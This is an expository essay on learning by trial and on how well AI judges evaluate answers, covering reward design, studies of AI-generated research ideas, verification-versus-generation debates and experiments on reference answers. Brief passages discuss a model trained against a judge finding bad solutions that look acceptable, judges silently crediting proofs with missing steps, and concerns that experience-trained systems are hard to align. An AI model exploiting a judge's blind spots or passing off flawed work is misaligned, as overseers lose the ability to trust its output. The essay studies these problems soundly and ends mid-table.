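Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with a single precise reward to open-ended ones with many rewards that seem ill-defined. They think this move is possible because so much in the world can be measured, such as sales, exam results, heart rates, energy use and whether a user reports feeling tired.

They propose letting the user influence which of these measurements count. A neural network would take in the program's interactions with the user and the environment, and turn them into a single reward. If the user asked for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. If the user wanted to learn Spanish, it might be a score in a Spanish exam. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination in response.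 Learning would then happen at two levels, with the program trying to improve the measurements and the user's feedback changing which ones it tried to improve.

A weighted sum is a simple version of this idea. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 0.7 to the share of players who finish a game and 0.3 to the share who ask to play again. Ninety per cent of players finish game A and 20% ask to play again, so A scores 0.69. For game B the shares are 60% and 80%, so it scores 0.66. The designer then sees that people finish A mostly out of politeness, and swaps the weights. Now A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.74, so the ranking has reversed without any new test.

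This is closer to open-ended work than chess is, because the standard can change along the way. It also keeps a person in charge of the standard. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can direct a large amount of independent learning, but the user has to notice when the measurements don't reflect what they want. For example, a game designer who never watches anyone play may not discover that players gave good feedback out of politeness.

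Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that steering these systems is much harder than the proposal suggests. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he accepts that systems trained by experience could become very powerful, but denies that their designers know even roughly how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare. Silver and Sutton present their proposal as a sketch and agree that correcting a reward by trial and error is not guaranteed to work.

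### Research ideas before and after the work

If judgments made in advance were reliable, there would be less reason to run trials. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such judgments directly in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by recruiting 43 experts to carry out some of the research ideas from earlier work. In that work, experts had compared ideas written by researchers with ideas generated by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They rated the AI's ideas higher and found them more novel.

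Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or the AI had written it. The 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas were all about new ways to prompt language models. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for the same ideas before and after participants carried them out.

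| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas' lead became significant on every measure except novelty. That test is less convincing, because several reviews of one paper are not independent evidence about the ideas.

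The early scores also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the ideas that first sounded most exciting tended to be rated less exciting afterwards, though 24 ideas are too few to be sure. Reviewers' scores are noisy, which weakens any correlation, so the early judgments may be more informative than these correlations make them look.

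The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before there were results, many reviewers assumed that a method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. The AI also tended to propose studies that were hard to carry out. One of its ideas relied on a dataset that did not exist, and six called for human evaluations that the participants replaced with automatic ones. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six and reached the same conclusions.

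Differences in the participants' efforts probably don't explain the result either. Those with human ideas worked longer, an average of 113 hours against 94, but reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for following the original idea. A bigger limitation is that the study covered only one narrow kind of AI research and a model that is now old. The final scores were also still opinions, so the experiment supports showing evaluators results but doesn't show that a measurement could replace them.

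In a 2026 chemistry project, a trial revealed a mistake that nobody had suspected. UA.News reports in *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* that an AI system proposed a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks. It planned 384 experiments, chemists adjusted the plan, and a robotic laboratory carried it out. The nitrogen did not come off as expected. The chemists eventually found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. Neither they nor the AI had noticed this beforehand, so asking them whether they agreed on the original plan would have given false reassurance. One experiment had worked without the ingredient that caused the trouble, so the team replaced that ingredient and adjusted other conditions. The next series succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts, and the last in 6 of 7.

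When an experiment runs entirely on a computer, a program can also try out the ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns a language model's research ideas into code, runs the code and uses the result as a reward. An evolutionary search, in which models used earlier results to develop new ideas, clearly beat the standard solutions. Reinforcement learning was less successful. It raised the average reward but not the highest one, because the models settled on simple ideas and their ideas became less varied.

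The design of the reward may have contributed to this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same pattern, explains that one of the tasks scored each idea by the accuracy of the resulting model, or zero if the code failed to run. Suppose an ambitious idea reaches 80% accuracy but runs only one time in five, while a simple one always runs and reaches 50%. The ambitious idea scores 0.16 on average and the simple one 0.5, so training favours the simple one, though a researcher looking for a breakthrough might prefer the ambitious one. Both rewards come from real trials, but they measure the programmer's ability to carry out an idea as well as the quality of the idea.

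### The cost of trying

Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 a review. Evaluating 43 ideas took nearly 4,400 hours of the participants' work and, at those rates, cost about $123,000, excluding computing. Researchers had deliberately kept these ideas small enough to finish in three months. AlphaZero, by contrast, could play millions of games because losing one costs almost nothing.

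Some trials also can't be repeated or undone. A new drug can harm the people who take it in a trial, and Silver and Sutton note that real-world drug trials can't be completed overnight. They suggest that an AI system working on global warming might be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels, but there is only one atmosphere to experiment on. Board game designers have a smaller version of this problem, since each group of friends can play a game for the first time only once. Evolution involved such losses in huge numbers, but most designers can't accept that many.

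As AI makes ideas easier to produce, the shortage of trials becomes more noticeable. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

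Checking also takes some of the time that AI saves. Scientists who reported a net saving gained just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it verifying the AI's output.

Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey's researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that it did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A longer list of hypotheses could contain more good ideas, more bad ones or both, and it is hard to know which without testing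 them.

A laboratory that can test only ten of a hundred ideas still has to judge in advance which ten to try. Silver and Sutton's approach allows for this, because they want programs to build models that predict the consequences of an action, including its reward, and to correct those models as results come in. AlphaZero's evaluator similarly judged positions before the game was over. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past research to estimate which new ideas will work. The disagreement with supporters of learned judges is then mainly about whether to train a judge on what people thought of an idea or on what happened when someone tried it.

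Records of outcomes cover only the ideas that somebody chose to try. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a questionnaire in which scientists rated the novelty, feasibility and likely truth of hypotheses connected with a paper they had already published. Some hypotheses came from that paper and others from an AI. The scientists knew how their own hypotheses had turned out, but they could only forecast the result of an untested alternative.

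Choosing the ten also means deciding what to aim for. Codreanu thinks AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but one hypothesis may be cheap to test and add little, while another is expensive, uncertain and possibly far more important. The best choice can also depend on who is asking. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) reports that Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in biochemistry, asked Google's Co-Scientist system for ways to attack MYC, a protein involved in most cancers. The system produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which surprised and impressed Pertl's laboratory. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request but limited it to the time and budget of a doctorate, and the system found no viable hypothesis.

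Measuring a consequence also does not guarantee that it is the right one to measure, or that it is measured at the right time. Comparing Copernicus's predictions with the actual positions of the planets was a well-grounded test, but it did not clearly favour his system over Ptolemy's. Silver and Sutton allow for steps that look bad at first and prove useful later. Temporal-difference learning can pass credit back to such steps, but only after the benefit has arrived and only if someone has counted it as a benefit.

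## Whether judging a solution is easier than producing it

Many people expect that judging an idea generally takes much less skill than having one. Readers enjoy novels they could not have written, and a teacher marks an essay in less time than the pupil took to write it. This difference would help a laboratory that has a hundred ideas but only enough money to test ten. If the same holds for machines, a judge can be less capable than the system it judges, and people can delegate work they could not do themselves.

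Computer science has an exact version of this expectation. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A sudoku with 50 empty squares has 9^50, or about 5 × 10^47, ways to fill them. A clever solver needs to try very few of these, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Nobody had proved this by early December 2026. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku and crosswords as prime examples of tasks that are easier to verify than to solve,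 and calls this asymmetry one of the most important ideas in AI.

### Problems chosen for being easy to check

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that judging a solution seems easier than producing one because people draw on a biased selection of problems. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, then checking can be easier than finding for such problems, but this does not establish a general law.

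A small change to the wording of a problem can make its solutions harder to check. We can confirm that a route through some towns is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up the distances. Confirming that it is the shortest route requires showing that no other route is shorter, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every large set of towns.

Wentworth's own example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "Hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a checker existed, we could write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the checker predicts that it would halt, the contrary program runs for ever. Otherwise, the contrary program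 stops. When we give the contrary program its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about it.

Some short programs are hard to judge. A program of a few lines can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stop if it finds one, but deciding whether it halts requires settling the conjecture.

Critics replied that Wentworth was comparing producing one easy example with judging all possible examples. One of them imagines asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is twelve inches tall, anyone can see that it qualifies. If it is 6.0000001 inches tall, checking it requires a very precise instrument and a definition of where a pile ends, but we can just ask for more sand. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts has to judge only the program they are given, and if it is the Goldbach program, they can send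 it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

A judge can also ask the producer for evidence. Multiplying the primes 89 and 97 gives 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 may need to try two dozen divisors to confirm that it is the product of two primes, and for numbers with many hundreds of digits the search becomes impractical. If the producer also supplies 89 and 97, the judge only has to multiply them and check that both are prime. A judge can refuse any solution that comes without an argument simple enough to follow. This is a good policy for mathematics and for much software. It helps less with a board game, because a designer's reasons for thinking that players will love it are much weaker evidence than a pair of factors.

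When a problem has only one right answer, as a sum or a yes-or-no question does, judging an answer is never much harder than producing one, because anyone who can solve the problem can check an answer by solving it again and comparing. But a designer who has invented a great game cannot check a rival's game this way, since both games could be great and have nothing in common.

### A producer who exploits the judge's errors

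Sending back doubtful cases protects the judge only if bad solutions look doubtful. Wentworth points out that a producer who wants their work accepted may look for bad solutions that seem fine. The judge then has to correctly judge every solution the producer might find, which brings back the difficulty of the halting problem. Training a model to score well with a judge can create this pressure even if nobody intends to deceive.

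In computer security, judging code can be harder than writing it. Programmers can keep to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to work with whatever methods someone else chose. The reviewer also has to check all of the code, because an attacker needs to hide only one security hole.

The critics answered that a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out, so a second program could search for flaws and the judge would only have to check its reports. One critic had looked at entries in a contest for code that seems harmless but secretly misbehaves, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks after an explanation.

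Wentworth argued that people would rarely notice a flaw whose explanation they could not follow, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. He thinks juries often fail to recognise a sound objection to a lawyer's argument, although juries can be unreliable for other reasons too. Another participant added that confirming every reported flaw does not show that no others remain.

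For software, experiments can partly settle this dispute. If someone alleges a security hole and the judge cannot follow the explanation, that person can carry out the attack to see whether it works. Researchers could also measure how much time and expertise a judge needs to confirm each flaw. When two critics disagree about whether a game's long turns are tedious or suspenseful, no comparable test can show which of them is right.

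### Choosing a fridge

In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the belief that solutions are generally easy to check, though several readers denied that this was Christiano's view. Wentworth disagrees with that belief. He expects most of the things in his house, from the keyboard to the fridge, to be worse than they could have been at little extra cost, because buyers do not notice the faults in the shop and manufacturers therefore have little reason to fix them.

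Choosing a fridge is an example of a task without a written test. Wentworth wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He says he could not write a test for this, even one that could use a perfect simulation of him, because neither his stated values nor his actual choices quite match his long-term values. He concludes that the problem is not in NP.

One reader corrected this by pointing out that complexity theory deals with problems already stated as computations. Counting all the ways to make a logical formula true is probably outside NP, but we can describe how to do it, by trying every combination and counting the ones that work. We cannot describe any computation, however slow, for the value of a fridge. If we had a quick formula for it, choosing a fridge would be easy, since we could calculate the value of each one on sale and buy the best. Designing a great board game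 has the same problem, so we could not learn how hard a game is to judge from a proof about P and NP or from a faster computer.

Other readers thought Wentworth had confused "easier" with "easy". People can tell a chair is comfortable without being able to build one. Its hidden faults make judging harder than producing only if building a better chair would be easier than noticing the faults. Wentworth replied that his desk and screen had given him a sore neck, and that the cause was hard to find because he had adjusted his posture without thinking. A buyer can get the properties that are easy to check, but these may not include all the ones that matter.

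The critics seem right that judging a solution is easier than producing one, but a judge may still not be good enough. Someone who plays a new game for an evening can tell that it is dull, even if they could not have designed a better one. But they may not be able to tell that an exciting game will become predictable by the tenth evening.

Whether judging is easier than producing can also depend on the size of the work. Another reader of the essay, who writes software, finds it hard to take over when a colleague has done one step of a larger plan, but reviewing a finished feature takes much less time than writing it. The most open-ended judgment, whether the feature was worth building, is also hard, and the answer may become clear only after people have used the feature for a few months.

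### How many labels a judge can save

Mathematical results can make parts of this dispute more precise. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies how much expert work a machine judge can save when researchers estimate what share of a model's answers are good. The experts and the judge each rate an answer "good" or "bad". The expert verdicts, called labels, serve as the ground truth but are expensive, while the judge's verdicts are cheap but may be biased.

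Researchers can correct the bias by having experts label a random sample of the answers and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts on the same sample:

estimate = (judge's average on the unlabelled answers) + (experts' average − judge's average on the labelled answers).

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a large number of unlabelled answers. On the answers that experts have labelled, the judge accepts 82% and the experts accept 74%, so the judge's rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%. This estimate is right on average, but the correction is uncertain if there are few labels.

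Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 for the same precision, however many verdicts the judge gives. The proof assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. It covers methods that give the right result on average and use only a random sample of labels and the judge's verdicts.

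The proof has two steps. If n labels would be enough without a judge, the best possible method with a judge still needs at least

(1 − ρ²) · n

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. It then remains to show that ρ² cannot exceed one half. An example with 1,000 answers helps to explain why.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 820 | 80 |
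| Bad answers | 20 | 80 |

The model is right 900 times, and the judge agrees with the experts on 820 + 80 = 900 answers, but half of the answers it rejects are good. Whenever a judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, at least half of its rejections are mistakes, which keeps its correlation with the experts low. Here ρ² is about 0.34, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed only from 1,000 to about 660.

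Even a high rate of agreement can therefore accompany a completely wrong ranking. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks other models by its own answers. Models A and B both get those 70 right, and A gets 10 more right while B gets 20 more. The judge is wrong on these extra questions, so it marks 10 of A's correct answers and 20 of B's as wrong. A therefore scores 90 and B scores 80, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions if the models are right wherever the judge is right. Correcting for bias restores the ranking, but in this situation using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most one ninth.

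In the tests with real models, the possible savings were usually well below half. They exceeded half when strong models judged a much weaker one. They also slightly exceeded half for a model only a little weaker than the judge, when the judge gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts.

The theorem assumes a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at answering, so it doesn't show that judging is hard. If judging is much easier than the task, a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by much more. For a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit for the correction method rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20, so 50 labels might replace 1,000. The theorem also concerns only a model's average score. A judge that doesn't measure that average well could still be useful for picking the best of a hundred designs.

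### What a judge cannot learn without labels

A judge without any labels faces a stricter limit, at least when it has to measure calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The calibration error is the average gap,

E|η(p) − p|,

where p is the stated confidence and η(p) is the share of correct answers among those given with that confidence.

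Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that a judge given only questions, answers and confidence levels cannot put a useful bound on a model's calibration error in the worst case. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence. If 800 answers are correct, the calibration error is 0; if only 500 are correct, it is 0.3. The judge has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same estimate. An estimate of 0.15 is off by 0.15 in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. In general, if the true error could be either 0 or δ, the judge's estimate is off by at least δ/2 in one of the two cases. Using a more capable judge or more unlabelled answers does not lower this minimum.

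This proof requires both worlds to be possible. If the questions are multiplications, a judge that knows arithmetic can work out which answers are correct, which rules out a world where 7 × 8 is not 56. Such a judge in effect supplies its own labels. The theorem therefore applies to judges that assume nothing about how questions and answers relate to the truth, much like the no-free-lunch theorem for learning. It also concerns calibration, not quality in general, so a judge could still reliably prefer the better of two answers without knowing how often either model is right.

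Labels help, but Wang also shows that auditors need more of them as models improve. If a model's error rate is ε, detecting a calibration gap of about the same size takes roughly 1/ε labels. Suppose one model fails once in 1,000 answers and another fails twice. A random sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no failure by the first model and an 82% chance of containing none by the second, so the two models look the same in most samples. Auditors still need labels, but they can do better by choosing which answers to label.

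### Tests that the model has already seen

Labels can also become less useful, because a model that saw a test during training may have memorised the answers. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (2026), Kunal Talwar, a researcher at Apple, asks when an old test can still measure a model accurately. Talwar imagines a learner, Lauren, who releases a model, and an evaluator, Evelyn, who has a random sample of labelled examples. Lauren may have trained the model on the same sample, and Evelyn knows nothing about how Lauren built it.

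If Evelyn can see only the model's answers on the sample, she can measure it accurately only when a small number of inputs account for most of its use. For every number t, there must be a set U_t of at most t inputs with

Pr(x ∉ U_t) ≤ a_t,

where x is a random input and a_t can be made as small as we like by choosing a suitable t. The proof again uses two cases that look identical. Two models give the same correct answers on the sample, but one is also right everywhere else and the other is wrong everywhere else. If inputs outside the sample make up 40% of the model's use, their true scores differ by 40 points, and Evelyn's estimate is off by at least 20 points for one of them.

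When the condition holds, memorising the test does little harm. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, the 10,000 most common words account for nearly 93% of the total. Suppose Evelyn tests a speech program on all 10,000, and it pronounces them correctly 95% of the time, weighted by how often they occur. Its accuracy on the whole collection must then be between about 88% and 95%, however it pronounces the rare words. It doesn't matter whether the program memorised the common words, since those are the words people want it to pronounce.

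An old test still needs more labels than a fresh one. To measure a score to within α, Evelyn needs on the order of 1/α² fresh labels, but about k/α² old ones if k inputs account for nearly all of the use. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.05, that is roughly 400 fresh labels or 400,000 old ones, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. She needs so many old labels because Lauren's model might make its errors on the inputs that the sample under-represents.

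Evelyn can do better if she can ask the model new questions, even when she doesn't know the right answers. This works when the answers to different questions are related. Suppose a program is meant to multiply every number by the same constant. To check its answer for 12, Evelyn can run it on two numbers that differ by 12, such as 42 and 30. If it returns 294 and 210, the answer for 12 should be 294 − 210 = 84. If the program is wrong on about 5% of numbers and she picks the pair at random, the difference will be wrong at most about 10% of the time, and a majority vote over many such pairs is almost always right. Computer scientists call this procedure a self-corrector.

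Evelyn can use the procedure to find where the program departs from its own rule, and the old labelled examples to check whether that rule is correct. The rule is too simple to fit all the examples by memorising them and then be wrong elsewhere. But she still needs labels, because if the ones she has fit two different rules, a program that follows the wrong rule perfectly will pass every consistency test.

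These results don't settle whether judging is generally easier than producing. Talwar gives an example in each direction. Judging appears to be easier with a parity function, which reports whether a hidden selection of an input's bits contains an odd number of ones. If some of the labels are wrong, researchers believe that finding the hidden selection takes an impractical amount of computing, but Evelyn can still evaluate somebody else's program efficiently. Producing is easier when a score counts wrong answers but does not penalise a model for declining to answer. A model that declines every question gets a perfect score, while measuring another model's score still takes data.

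Talwar's negative result allows Lauren to be as uncooperative as possible. He leaves open whether a reasonable, verifiable restriction on her would make evaluation easier. He also assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, and does not examine whether a high score means what people think it means.

### When the labels are in dispute

All three results depend on the assumption that a correct label exists. For board games, researchers first have to decide what a label should record. If they choose something definite, such as whether most of a group of experienced players want to play again, the factor-of-two theorem can apply. It covers any biased judge, including people who give quick opinions. If a program then designs games beyond its judge's understanding, researchers could still need at least half as many verdicts from experienced players as they would without the judge.

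If one group loves long games and another hates them, the two groups will label the same games differently. A judge can at best halve the number of labels needed from each group. If the designers decide halfway through that a great game should also bring people together, they need new labels, because the old ones do not record whether a game does this. If nobody can say what the labels should record, the theorem's condition that the judge is no more accurate than the model has no clear meaning.

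Wang's argument also applies to a program that predicts, with 80% confidence, that players will love a game. The same rules could delight one group and bore another, so a judge who sees only the rules and the prediction has to rely on what it already knows about the players. That knowledge may be accurate, but the judge cannot find out how accurate by reading more rules. At some point, people have to play the games to test it.

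Talwar's condition is hard to meet in this field because no short list of games includes most of the ones designers might invent next, whereas a few thousand words make up most of what people say. An old test can still help if new games fall into familiar groups, just as Talwar suggests that pictures of dogs may cluster by breed. It helps little with a game that fits none of the groups, which may be the game designers most want to judge.

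Self-correction would need a rule that connects the verdicts on different games, and a few such rules exist. The verdict on two games should not depend on which the judge sees first, a test that GPT-4 failed in about a third of cases in 2023. The verdict also should not depend on how a game's rules are worded. A judge that prefers game A to game B, and B to game C, should usually prefer A to C. These checks need no labels and can expose an unreliable judge, but a judge that always prefers the game with fewer pieces would pass them all.

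## How judges do with and without a reference answer

A judge that can recognise only answers it could have produced is of little use for work beyond its own ability. To test for this weakness, researchers have had the same model grade the same answers with and without a reference answer. If judging takes much less knowledge than solving, the reference should make little difference. In most experiments it makes a large difference, especially on questions the judge itself gets wrong.

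### Questions the judge cannot answer

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. One question is about Abigail, who leases telephones for two years from April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two, and the task is to work out how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, at $10,500 a year, and counts nine months for 2023, or $7,875. A judge that has the reference can look for this number, but a judge without the reference has to know the accounting rule, or it may accept an answer that records only the $3,000 Abigail paid that year.

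The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the set that Zheng and colleagues wrote for their study of LLM judges. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to these questions. The researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

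Five of the models also served as judges. In one test, they received one correct and one wrong answer and had to pick the correct one. The table shows how well two of them agreed with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
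| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o was worse at judging the questions it got wrong mostly because it lacked the correct answers. Those questions may also be harder to judge, but that can't be the main explanation, because with a human reference it judged them nearly as well as the others. Giving it its own answer as a reference made its judgments worse, since it then compared both candidates with a wrong answer.

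Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Yet as a judge with human references, it agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without them. Comparing two texts is easier than solving an accounting problem, so a good reference can make up for a lot of missing knowledge.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers planted an error in the human references, kappa fell to 0.21, so a slightly wrong reference was worse than none. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models could judge accurately with a reference even on questions they had answered wrongly.

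These models are now old, and the professionals deliberately wrote questions with unambiguous answers. The study therefore shows what a judge needs to recognise a correct answer, which is only part of judging whether an answer is good.

### What a judge does without a reference

The results suggest that a judge without a reference either solves the problem itself and compares answers, or relies on surface signs such as fluency and confidence. Having to solve the problem would explain why judges do badly on questions they can't answer. Relying on surface signs would make them too generous, because wrong answers from a language model usually read well.

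In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they often accepted wrong answers without a reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme case. On a sample, the new verdicts generally matched those of human annotators. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before relying on it without them.

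Scores on a scale have the same problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts. The ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, apparently because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. Six models graded the same proofs with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. With both, OpenAI's o3 missed the experts' grade by 0.96 points on average, and its overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out. With neither, it missed by 1.68 points on average, and its grades were on average 0.92 points too high. All six models were too generous without the solution and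 scheme, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways judges wrongly approved proofs. Judges sometimes repeated a proof's faulty step and accepted it. In other cases the judge supplied a missing justification itself, didn't report the gap, and gave the proof's author credit for that justification.

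### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge that normally relies on its own answer may keep relying on it when the reference differs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones, using thirteen judges and questions from four collections. For example, a reference naming the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon might be changed to name another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random person unconnected to football. The judges then graded two answers against the new reference, one that matched it and one that matched the original.

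With random replacements for the reference answers to science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, and one that ignored the reference and relied on the facts would have scored zero. The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference they had been told to use.

The judges' own beliefs seem to cause the loss of accuracy. A judge's accuracy hardly fell when the replacement was something it already wrongly believed. The fall was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs. More forceful instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66 points, perhaps because the reasoning gave it more opportunity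 to reject an absurd reference, but helped slightly when the replacements were plausible.

The newer reasoning models follow a reference much more reliably. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, compared with 49 for GPT-4o, and a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason lost 14, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are not safer, and this does hold for several of the older models.

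A judge that refuses to follow a reference answer isn't always making a mistake. More than a third of GPT-4's reference answers in the earlier study were wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule a wrong reference and mark the answer correctly. Whether a judge should overrule the reference depends on whether the person using it wants the truth or a particular standard applied. A designer who wants long, slow games should check that the judge isn't judging by a more popular taste instead.

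### Errors that only the evidence reveals

A judge cannot detect some errors unless it sees the material that an answer is about. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it noticed the error once it could read the passages.

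The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, also had three judges decide whether documents supported 1,100 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that a judge classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it scored lower than the cheapest judge did with them.

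The errors a judge misses depend on where the evidence for them is. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by whether a reader could detect them from the text alone. Giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. The losses came from two translation tasks.

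A judge can do nearly as well with a small part of the source as with all of it. In a test on 166 answers, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, found 90.8% of the marked errors. With the whole source, it found 92.7% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The relevance of the source matters more than the amount provided. In a separate test, giving the judge the source for a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

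These counts of errors found are less certain than they look, because another language model decided whether each complaint matched an error that people marked. With this method, seeing the source raised the share of errors found in a larger sample from 65% to 91%, but a stricter rule showed no gain. The results for the 1,100 claims don't have this problem, because people labelled each claim directly.

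### Acting on the judge's reports

Many AI systems automatically revise their work when a judge reports a problem. Kumar and colleagues tested whether this helps on three tasks that a program could score: following instructions such as a word limit, answering questions and solving arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage correct before and after one revision.

| | Instructions | Questions | Arithmetic |
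|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Feedback from a judge without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
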